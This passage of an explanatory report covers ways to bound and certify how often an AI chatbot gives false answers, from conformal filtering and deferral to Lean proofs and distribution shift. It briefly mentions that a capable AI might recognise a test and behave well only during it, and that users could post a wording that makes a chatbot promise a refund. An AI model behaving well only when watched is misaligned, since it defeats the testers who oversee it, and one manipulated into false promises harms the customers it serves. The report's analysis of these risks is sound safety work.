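The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly. For a birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the statements judged valid and the probability that the training text gives them. It is normally small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could match the text better by rescaling its probabilities. A base model that sorts 30% of birthday statements wrongly will therefore state a wrong birthday at least 59% of the time, minus δ.

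Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. To estimate how many it hasn't seen, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections, the largest being (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. That comes to 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

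The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so real error rates should be higher. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, treats anything the source documents could contain as a "fact", so a mistake in Wikipedia would count as one.

A model that has to pick one of C options, with exactly one right and no "I don't know", faces a bound without δ:

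error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible misclassification rate

The last factor is the lowest error rate that any model of the same kind could reach. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must be wrong at least half the time.

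A model can avoid errors by abstaining. For example, a program that answers only from a calculator and a database of checked answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never makes an error. It also imitates ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large and the theorem allows an error rate of zero. A base model will use "I don't know" only about as often as its training text does, so developers have to train the model, or build something around it, to abstain when it would otherwise guess.

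The birthday argument is weaker for a refund chatbot, which can read the railway's conditions instead of recalling them. But it can still misread them or fail to find the right clause, and then it has the same choice between guessing and abstaining.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses and no chance if it says it doesn't know.

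OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, compares two of its models of the time on a set of hard factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher. The more cautious model gave almost as many right answers and only about a third as many wrong ones, which is a very good tradeoff. But its error rate when it did answer is still terrible. The last row, which OpenAI doesn't report, shows that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

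Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right then expects to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. AA-Omniscience's net score, in which a wrong answer cancels one right answer, corresponds to a target of 50%. A target of 75% needs a penalty of 3 (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3), and the railway's limit of 2% false answers would need a penalty of 49.

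If the chatbot's confidence scores exactly matched its chance of being right, answering only when the score was above 98% would meet the railway's limit. Language models' stated confidence is usually much less reliable than that, so a certifier has to use checked examples to measure how often answers with a given score are right.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply conformal prediction, an established statistical method for setting such cutoffs, to the separate claims in an answer. The procedure, with the railway's chatbot as the example, is:

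1. Draw n questions from real use, collect the chatbot's answers and split each answer into claims. This is the calibration set.
2. Have a program score each claim between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true, and have experts mark each claim true or false.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. If the chatbot keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if there are no false claims.
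4. Sort the n thresholds from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff. Here α is the share of answers that may contain a false claim, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Split and score every later answer in the same way, delete the claims at or below the cutoff, and have a language model join the rest into readable text.

Suppose one of the calibration answers, to a passenger whose train was cancelled, contains these claims:

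| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| You can get a full refund | 0.95 | Yes |
| You can apply online | 0.90 | Yes |
| You have 28 days to apply | 0.75 | Yes |
| The money arrives within 5 days | 0.60 | No |

The threshold for this answer is 0.60. If the tester has 99 such answers and sets α at 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that cutoff is 0.80 and a later passenger gets the same four claims with the same scores, the chatbot will delete both the false claim and the true one about the deadline.

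The guarantee is that, for a new question drawn like the calibration questions:

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof requires only that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 99 calibration questions and the new one could have arrived was equally likely. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown because no expert has checked the answer. Exchangeability means that this threshold, ranked with the other 99 thresholds, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties. With probability 90/100 it is among the lowest 90, so it is no higher than the cutoff and the chatbot deletes every false claim. With probability 10/100 at least one false claim survives. For other values of n and α, the probability of deleting every false claim is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target.

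The guarantee holds for any scores, even random ones, but random scores would make the cutoff so high that little text would be left. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by having GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and scoring each claim by how many of those answers repeated it. The proof assumes that the experts' labels are right and that the language model in step 5 doesn't change what the claims mean.

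The conformal procedure needs fewer checked answers than the binomial bound, but its guarantee is weaker. With n checked answers, the smallest α it can handle is 1/(n + 1), so 49 answers are enough for a limit of 2%, whereas the binomial bound needs at least 149.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, so the true level for the one set the tester has may be higher or lower. With 99 answers and the 90th threshold, the true level for a particular set follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1/101), or about three percentage points. For roughly one set in 20, the true level is below 84.6%, which means more than 15% of the filtered answers contain a false claim.

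A certifier who wants 95% confidence that the true level is at least 90% should use the 95th threshold instead. About 2.5% of calibration sets would then give a true level below 90%, compared with about 6% for the 94th threshold. This choice is equivalent to using the exact binomial bound, since the 95th threshold leaves false claims in four of the 99 calibration answers. The stricter threshold also makes the chatbot delete more.

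Mohri and Hashimoto measured a larger spread, with a standard deviation of about nine points. They had only 50 checked answers for each task and split them evenly between calibration and testing, so some of the spread came from the small test set.

The guarantee also averages over questions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. In an earlier example, 5% of the railway's questions were about compensation after a missed connection. The chatbot could make a false claim in every one of those answers and still meet a 90% target, if it did so in no more than about 5% of the others.

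It would be better to promise 90% for each kind of question, but Barber and colleagues explain why a method that makes no assumptions about the data can't usefully do this. It can guarantee its level for every individual case only by making predictions too vague to be useful, which for a chatbot would mean deleting nearly everything. They then tried a weaker promise, covering every group above a certain size. A simple way to keep it is to multiply the allowed error rate by the smallest group's share of questions. To promise 90% for any group that makes up at least 5% of questions, the railway would need an overall error rate of 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Then, even if all the errors fell in one group, at most 10% of its answers would be wrong. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this.

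The tester can avoid this problem by naming the groups in advance. Each group can then be calibrated separately, but this requires a full calibration set for each. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) presents a method that handles several groups at once and tests it on thousands of short biographies by GPT-3.5. With a single cutoff, the error rate depended on how many people had looked up the subject on Wikipedia. The new method held the target for both famous and obscure people by keeping more claims about the famous and fewer about the obscure. The guarantee allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the scores weren't good enough to give a useful guarantee of none.

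Using one calibration set to guarantee a level with high confidence doesn't guarantee that level for each topic. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) notes that methods that do this still generally average over the questions. To promise anything about missed connections, the railway would have to treat them as a separate group.

### How much of the answer is left

In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, filtering worked fairly well for tasks GPT-4 was already good at. On mathematics problems, it raised the share of wholly correct answers by about 15 percentage points while deleting around 10% of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, a similar gain required deleting about a quarter of the claims. Biographies were much harder. Only 25–30% of the originals were free of false claims, and the filter had to remove about half of the text to reach 80%.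 One biography of a Romanian activist and historian kept only his dates of birth and death, nationality, region and the word "activist".

The losses were larger for medical questions. With a 90% target, Cherian and colleagues kept 24% of GPT-3.5's claims on average using Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring method, and 39% after training a better combination of scores. For a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required, the 90% filter removed almost the entire answer.

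Cherian and colleagues instead lower the guaranteed probability that an answer is free of errors until most of the answer can be kept. They aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims and to tell the user the probability for the remaining text. For the shingles question, this kept nearly all of the answer, with a probability of 63%. Across the medical questions, the probabilities were mostly between 50% and 85% and matched the measured error rates well. Such an answer is more informative than an empty reply, but a patient can't do much with medical advice that has a 37% chance of containing a false claim. The labels were also weak, because GPT-3.5 compared its own claims with reference answers that were often written by a language model.

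Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims. If 60 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 of the other 40 contain a false claim, the system meets its 90% target, but a quarter of the non-empty answers are wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also report the share of answers that aren't empty and the share of non-empty answers that are wholly true. They also check whether the remaining text still answers the question. Although they gave the model a reference text that contained the information it needed, they found that filtering at high targets left too little to be useful.

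Better scores would help, and they needn't take much computation. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained only to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Within one family of models, a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well as one with 32 billion.

A looser guarantee limits the average share of unsupported claims in an answer, instead of the share of answers that contain any. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies this guarantee to systems that describe images. One unsupported claim among 20 then counts as a 5% error instead of a failed answer, so the filter can keep more text. An empty answer still counts as error-free.

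Deleting claims can also make a true answer misleading. In the refund example, the filter removed the deadline and kept "You can get a full refund", which would mislead a passenger who applies on day 40, after the deadline. Every remaining claim is true, but under the railway's own rules an answer is false if it omits a condition that changes the outcome. Mathematical arguments have the same problem, because a conclusion makes little sense without the step before it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that records which claims depend on which and keeps only coherent sets of claims, but someone has to know the dependencies first.

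Mohri and Hashimoto's general theorem allows a simpler solution, because the tester can define correctness in any way that counts an empty answer as correct. Experts could therefore judge each shortened version of a calibration answer as a whole, and reject any version that lacks a necessary condition. That answer's threshold would be the lowest one above which every version passes. This takes more of the experts' time, since an answer with four claims has up to four non-empty versions, but the guarantee would then cover what the passenger reads.

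### Passing questions to a person

Another option is for the chatbot to give its answer intact if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise pass the question to a member of staff. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested this with 11 small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge covers school science, and TruthfulQA is designed to attract wrong answers based on common misconceptions.

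Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. For every possible confidence threshold, Shen counted the answers above it in a calibration set of 200 questions and the errors among them, then calculated the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate. The certified threshold is the lowest one whose bound is within the limit. Trying many thresholds makes a bad model more likely to pass by luck, so Shen divided the 5% risk by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence.

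This guarantee is closer to what a certifier wants. It limits the share of wrong answers among the questions the system answers, so refusing every question doesn't count as a success. It holds with 95% confidence for the calibration set the tester actually has, and applies only to the task it was calibrated for.

Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task passed with a 20% limit on errors:

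| Model and task | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model passed with a 10% limit, not even the one in the first row, whose error rate on the test questions was only 8.1%. The calibration set was too small. With 20 thresholds, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 8 errors and still pass a 10% limit, but a model with an 8.1% error rate will make about 16. Such a model would need roughly 2,000 calibration questions for an even chance of passing. Chance also affected the results at the 20% limit. Gemma3-12B failed on school science although it got only 10.8% of the test questions wrong, while Qwen2.5-7B passed despite getting 12.1% wrong when it answered everything.

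The other obstacle was that the models' confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the model and task; chance would give 50%. Without deferral, Qwen2.5-14B got 21.5% of the misconception questions wrong, and it had to leave more than half of them unanswered to bring that down to 14.2% (third row of the table). Rescaling the confidence so that answers marked "90" are right 90% of the time doesn't help, because rescaling doesn't change which answers rank above others.

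These are small models, mostly from 2024, and newer ones should do better on both tasks. But the arithmetic for 200 questions would be the same for any model.

### Choosing among whole answers

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid both answers with parts cut out and unnecessary refusals. The system writes 20 complete answers to each question, scores the claims in each answer and multiplies those scores together, so an answer whose claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 gets 0.68. It discards every answer below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random. This is called posterior sampling because it draws from the model's answers after taking the scores into account.

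If no answer reaches the threshold, the system has to abstain, so Emmenegger and colleagues include abstention as an extra option with a fixed weight, 0.1 in their experiments. The probability of abstaining is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × share of answers that reach the threshold)

The system abstains 10% of the time even if all 20 answers pass, and 53% of the time if only two pass. The railway promised to answer at least 85% of questions, so the chatbot can abstain on at most 15%, and this setting would use up most of that even if every question were easy. A smaller weight reduces the needless refusals but makes the method's approximations less reliable.

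For each calibration question, the tester calculates the probability that the system would pick an answer with a false claim. The tester then chooses the lowest threshold at which these probabilities, plus 1 for the unseen question, add up to no more than α(n + 1). A small adjustment ensures that raising the threshold never increases the estimated risk. Like Mohri and Hashimoto's, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and questions, and it counts abstentions as successes.

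Emmenegger and colleagues compared the two methods on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, using answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Posterior sampling did clearly better on the mathematics, where each step depends on earlier ones. Once the target reached about 60%, deleting claims left a large share of solutions incomplete. Posterior sampling lost fewer solutions, and those it gave were more often complete as the target rose.

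When posterior sampling answered, it wrote fuller and more helpful biographies, but it also refused more often. With refusals counted, the language model that graded the results judged the shortened biographies better. The biographies from posterior sampling were also slightly less likely to be wholly true, which is possible because the guarantee covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains. No people rated the results, so it isn't clear which method users would prefer.

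Posterior sampling also requires 20 answers for every question, and someone has to label all 20 for each calibration question. For a refund chatbot, where a missing condition can make an answer false, whole answers are probably worth the extra computation.

### Stating both rates

The guarantees are easy to confuse because "at most 10% errors" means something different for each method:

| Method | What the limit applies to | Empty answers and refusals | Confidence |
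|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal factuality | Filtered answers with a false claim, as a share of all questions | Count as successes | Average over calibration sets |
| *IntroConformal* | Average share of unsupported claims in an answer | Count as zero error | Average over calibration sets |
| Certified deferral | Wrong answers, as a share of questions answered | Left out | 95% for the set used |
| Posterior sampling | Answers with a false claim, as a share of all questions | Count as successes | Average over calibration sets |

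Of the four methods, only certified deferral limits the figure in the railway's claim (under 2% of answers materially false, with at least 85% of questions answered). But the railway can use any of them to build its chatbot. It can choose a cutoff using one set of checked answers, keep that cutoff fixed, and then have the tester test the chatbot and its filter together as a new system.

The tester would put, say, 1,000 fresh questions to that system and count every empty answer and refusal as an abstention. If the system answers 880 questions and no more than 10 of those answers are false, the exact binomial upper bound on its error rate is under the 2% limit. The same method gives a lower bound of about 86% on its answer rate, so the system would pass on both counts. This test needs a second set of expert labels, but the tester doesn't have to correct for the number of cutoffs the company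 tried or trust the method used to choose the final one.

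## Domains where answers can be proved

The guarantees so far are statistical. They limit how many of a chatbot's answers are false, but a passenger who receives one answer can't tell whether it is false. In mathematics, and in a few other fields that people can describe with mathematical precision, a system can attach a proof to each answer. A computer checks the proof, and the system withholds any answer whose proof fails. The language model may still make mistakes all the time, but none reaches the user as a proved answer. However, the guarantee covers only a formal version of the answer, which may not mean the same as the sentence the user reads.

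### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that lets people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Microsoft developed one, Lean, in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians later adopted it.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. The proof then goes:

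1. a is even, so a = r + r for some r.
2. b is even, so b = s + s for some s.
3. Therefore a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), which is even by definition.

Lean turns this into a detailed record of which rule justifies each step, and a small program called the kernel checks the record. If step 3 had (r + s) + r on the right-hand side, the kernel would reject it. The kernel applies the same check whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote the proof. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) rely on this when they have AI systems write proofs about cryptographic software. A bad proof wastes some computing time, but the kernel rejects it.

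Users can cheat in Lean by adding false axioms or by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. A command lists everything a finished proof assumes, and the Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* accepts only three standard axioms.

The kernel also has to be correct. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for transforming whole numbers, is false. The proof gave no counterexample. Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), the kernel had failed to check part of certain nested data types, and Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the report.

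The main protection against such bugs is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that two such kernels are unlikely to share a bug.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals zero) has a real part of one half, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed.

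The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far too many for anyone to read. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, gives four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
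- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers had accepted the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the checker con-leche took just over three minutes and another, nanoda, took about 28. A third checker hit a computation limit on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised it. The proof used only the three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

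These checks established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics in his own proof. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he didn't yet understand it either, although the computer is "way pickier than I am" (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). Understanding the proof matters a great deal to mathematicians, but a certifier can manage without it because the certificate depends on the checkers and the formal statement.

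### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author thinks it means. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A faithful translation is:

for every N, there is a p such that p > N and both p and p + 2 are prime

Someone in a hurry might write:

for every N, there is a p such that both p and p + 2 are prime

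The second version looks similar, but p = 3 satisfies it for every N, since 3 and 5 are prime. It has a one-line proof, which every kernel would rightly accept. If its author named it "TwinPrimeConjecture", a careless reader might think the conjecture had been proved. The Lean community's guide warns about this with a made-up statement called "TheRiemannHypothesis". It adds that users can even redefine the whole numbers, so that a familiar-looking theorem is about something else.

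The danger was small for the real Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained the formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have shaped it to fit the proof. Their project had also used the library's theory of these functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes, which would have been hard with a badly wrong definition. Sutherland also tested the statement's meaning by checking whether the new proof could yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

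Few claims are checked this carefully. An AI system that answers thousands of questions a day would have to translate each one without number theorists reviewing the translation.

### Rules in logic

Some legal and company rules are precise enough to translate. Researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, mentions. A railway could try the same with its refund conditions, one of which might read: "You can get a refund if we cancel your train or it arrives more than an hour late and you apply within 28 days." The railway means the deadline to apply to everybody, but the sentence allows two translations:

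| | Formal rule | Cancelled train, application on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | (cancelled or delay > 60) and days ≤ 28 | No refund |
| Unfaithful | cancelled or (delay > 60 and days ≤ 28) | Refund |

With the second rule, the chatbot could give a passenger on day 40 a valid proof that the railway owes a refund, even though no refund is owed.

Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that build chatbots. A language model first turns a company's policy document into variables and logical rules, which employees can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into logical statements. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then compares the translations with the rules.

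Write R for the rules, F for the facts in the question and C for the claim in the answer. If R and F don't contradict each other, there are three possible results:

- C is valid if R, F and "not C" can't all be true.
- C is invalid if R, F and C can't all be true.
- Otherwise the rules don't settle C, often because the question leaves out a fact.

If a passenger asked about a cancelled train without giving the date, the answer would get the third result, and a good chatbot would ask for the date. The method therefore catches answers that are right only under a condition nobody has confirmed, which a check for supporting sentences can easily miss.

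Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". This figure measures how well the service judges answers against the policy. It is not the share of a chatbot's answers that are true, nor is it a mathematical guarantee. The solver's logic is exact, so most errors presumably come from translation, which language models redo for every question.

It also matters what the 99% is a percentage of. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them false. If the service stops 99% of false answers, it will let through an average of one false answer in every two batches of this size. If instead 99% of all its verdicts are right, ten are wrong, and in the worst case all ten approve false answers. About 1% of the approved answers would then be false, which is half of the railway's 2% limit. The claim is also "up to" 99%, so the actual figure may be lower.

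*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), by Amazon researchers, is more specific. It reports over 99% soundness for a system of this design, meaning the system hardly ever marked an invalid statement as valid. That is the right error to minimise, but a buyer would also need to know what share of true answers the system approves.

Even when the translation is perfect, many rules contain words that logic alone can't apply to a case. If the railway refunds passengers in "exceptional circumstances", somebody has to decide whether a burst water main counts, and the solver can only reason from that decision.

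### Proofs about software

Software is a more natural subject for proofs, because a program is already written in a formal language. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Programmers had already written test programs that feed the libraries large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that the libraries meet them at 239 entry points, the places where a program hands data to a library. Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the new version.

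A proof can cover far more inputs than a test. A 100-byte file can have more than 10^240 different contents, so no test could try them all.

But each proof applies only to inputs up to a set size. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, took about 64 megabytes of input to trigger, so a correct proof that stopped at one megabyte would have missed it. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, one type of processor, in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. And they show only that a program doesn't crash with a memory error. An image decoder could meet that standard and still decode every photograph incorrectly.

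For software, part of the translation gap is between the mathematical model and the code that people run. Amazon has proved security properties of Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what, but the proofs apply to a model of Cedar written in Lean. According to Lean's website, Amazon connects the model to the production code by running both and comparing the results, which is testing rather than proof. Klaus and colleagues use tools that translate the production code into Lean automatically. This removes some human error, but the result then depends on the tools translating correctly.

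FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, has a similar gap. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. A certifier could use this to show internet users that the certified system is the one replying, a problem Evans and colleagues left open in 2021. The method has a high overhead, roughly 72 times per graphics processor, and it proves where a reply came from, not whether the reply is true. The system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the three match, and that someone has to read the Lean statements by hand.

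### How far proofs could spread

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. According to Anthropic, people spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2026, Mehta reports, AI agents at the start-up Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Later proofs can build on work like this. Confirming that a formal statement means the right thing will probably get easier more slowly, since people have to agree on what they meant.

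Some researchers want to extend the approach to AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

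Their case is partly that tests can miss rare failures, and that a capable system might recognise a test and behave well during it. A proof doesn't depend on observing the system fail. It also lets people use a powerful AI that they don't trust, since the AI can write the world model and the proof while people and simple programs check them. The Riemann hypothesis has since shown that, at least in mathematics, a small program can establish that an AI's argument is right even when no person could follow it in full.

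The world model is the harder part. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or society accurate enough for such proofs to guarantee much about the world. Even with a good model, a proof would need detailed data about the current state of the world, which is often impossible to collect. To prove that a drug won't harm a patient, a system would need a verified model of the human body and extensive data about that patient. A guarantee that the risk of harm is below one in a million means little if there is a 1% chance that the model omits an important interaction.

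Supporters reply that the model can be deliberately cautious, allowing for a wide range of outcomes instead of predicting one, and that the system can stop when its observations fall outside that range. This is plausible for a machine in a factory, where engineers control most of what happens. It helps less with general questions. For example, a model that allows for every way a patient might react will seldom let the system prove anything useful.

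A single answer from the refund chatbot can contain both provable and unprovable claims. The chatbot can prove that a passenger has 28 days to apply, because the railway's conditions set that deadline. It can't prove that the money will arrive within five days, because that depends on a payments office, a bank and staff absences. To support that claim, the railway would have to check how long past refunds took and assume that future ones will take about as long.

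## Whether a bound holds outside the tested conditions

A proof that passengers have 28 days to apply for a refund stays valid until the railway changes its conditions. A statistical bound is more fragile, because it also depends on passengers asking the kinds of questions the tester asked. A strike that brings questions about replacement buses can invalidate the bound, and so can a new refund deadline. Less obvious events can do the same:

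- The railway connects the chatbot to its phone line, and people who used to type "refund late train" now speak in long, rambling sentences.
- Somebody finds a wording that makes the chatbot promise a refund, and posts it online.
- The supplier changes the model's settings to save money.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of questions that leaves the chance of a wrong answer to any particular question the same. This alone can invalidate a certificate. In an earlier example, the chatbot was wrong on 6% of compensation questions and 1% of the others. Only 5% of questions concerned compensation, so the overall error rate was 1.25%. If a week of cancelled trains raises the share of compensation questions to 40%, the overall rate becomes 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 1% = 3%. This breaks the railway's promise to keep the rate under 2%, even though the chatbot is as accurate on each question as before.

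Filters that delete doubtful claims have the same weakness. A single cutoff meets its target only on average, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also reports. That average depends on how often people ask about the weak categories.

If the mix of questions changes but no question becomes more than B times as common, the error rate can't become more than B times as high, because each wrong answer counts at most B times as often as before. Compensation questions became eight times as common, so the 1.25% error rate could have risen to at most 10%. This limit doesn't help against hostile users, who can take a wording that one passenger in a million used last month and make it the most common question this month.

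### The cost of an untested share

Suppose a test shows an error rate of at most 1% on the topics that make up 95% of use, and nobody has tested the other 5%. In the worst case every answer to the untested questions is wrong, so the overall bound is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

More testing of the familiar topics barely lowers the overall bound. Lowering their bound from 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free answers instead of 299, and the overall bound falls only to 5.1%. It would still be 5% even if the chatbot never made a mistake on those topics.

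Testing the neglected topics is far more effective. With 72 error-free answers on them, the tester can bound their error rate at 5%, and the overall bound drops to 1.2%. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each bound needs 97.5% confidence, so the familiar topics now need 368 error-free answers instead of 299.

The overall bound is (1 − u) × b + u, where u is the untested share and b is the bound on the rest. When b is 1%, the railway can keep its promise of under 2% only if the untested share is below about 1%.

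The railway could assume that the chatbot gets at most 20% of the untested questions wrong, since assuming that it gets them all wrong may seem absurd. The overall bound is then 1.95%, which just meets the claim. But about half of that bound comes from the assumed 20% error rate, which nobody measured, and the certificate should state this.

The 5% also has to be measured. If 50 of 1,000 recent questions fall outside the tested topics, the true share could be as high as 6.3%, which raises the overall bound to 7.2%. This measurement takes little work because it only requires sorting questions by topic, not checking answers.

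### What happened when conditions changed

Experiments suggest that 20% would often be too optimistic. Shen, whose small models passed uncertain questions to a person, also took confidence thresholds chosen on school science questions and applied them to questions about common misconceptions. The limit was 20% wrong answers among the questions answered, and all five models exceeded it:

| Model | Misconception questions answered | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
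|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Only the two Qwen models were certified on school science at this limit, so the thresholds for the other three may already have been unreliable. The misconception questions are also designed to mislead. Still, the certified Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the limit by almost 11 percentage points, and four of the five models still answered nearly every question.

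Rescaling each model's confidence separately for each task helped one model, Gemma3-12B. Its error rate fell to 20.9%, but it then answered only about a third of the questions. Llama3.1-8B's error rate stayed at about 50% because its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-4B answered no questions.

Changing the model that writes the answers can also break a guarantee. Chen and colleagues filtered claims written by small open models, using a cutoff calibrated on 50 human-checked examples from GPT-4. The share of filtered answers free of false claims often fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest on mathematics problems. Calibrating on 50 examples from the model that wrote the answers worked better. With so few examples, some of the gap could be due to chance, but a supplier who changes the model behind a calibrated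 filter shouldn't expect the old cutoff to work. The same applies to changing the program that splits answers into claims, which Chen and colleagues also list as a possible source of shift.

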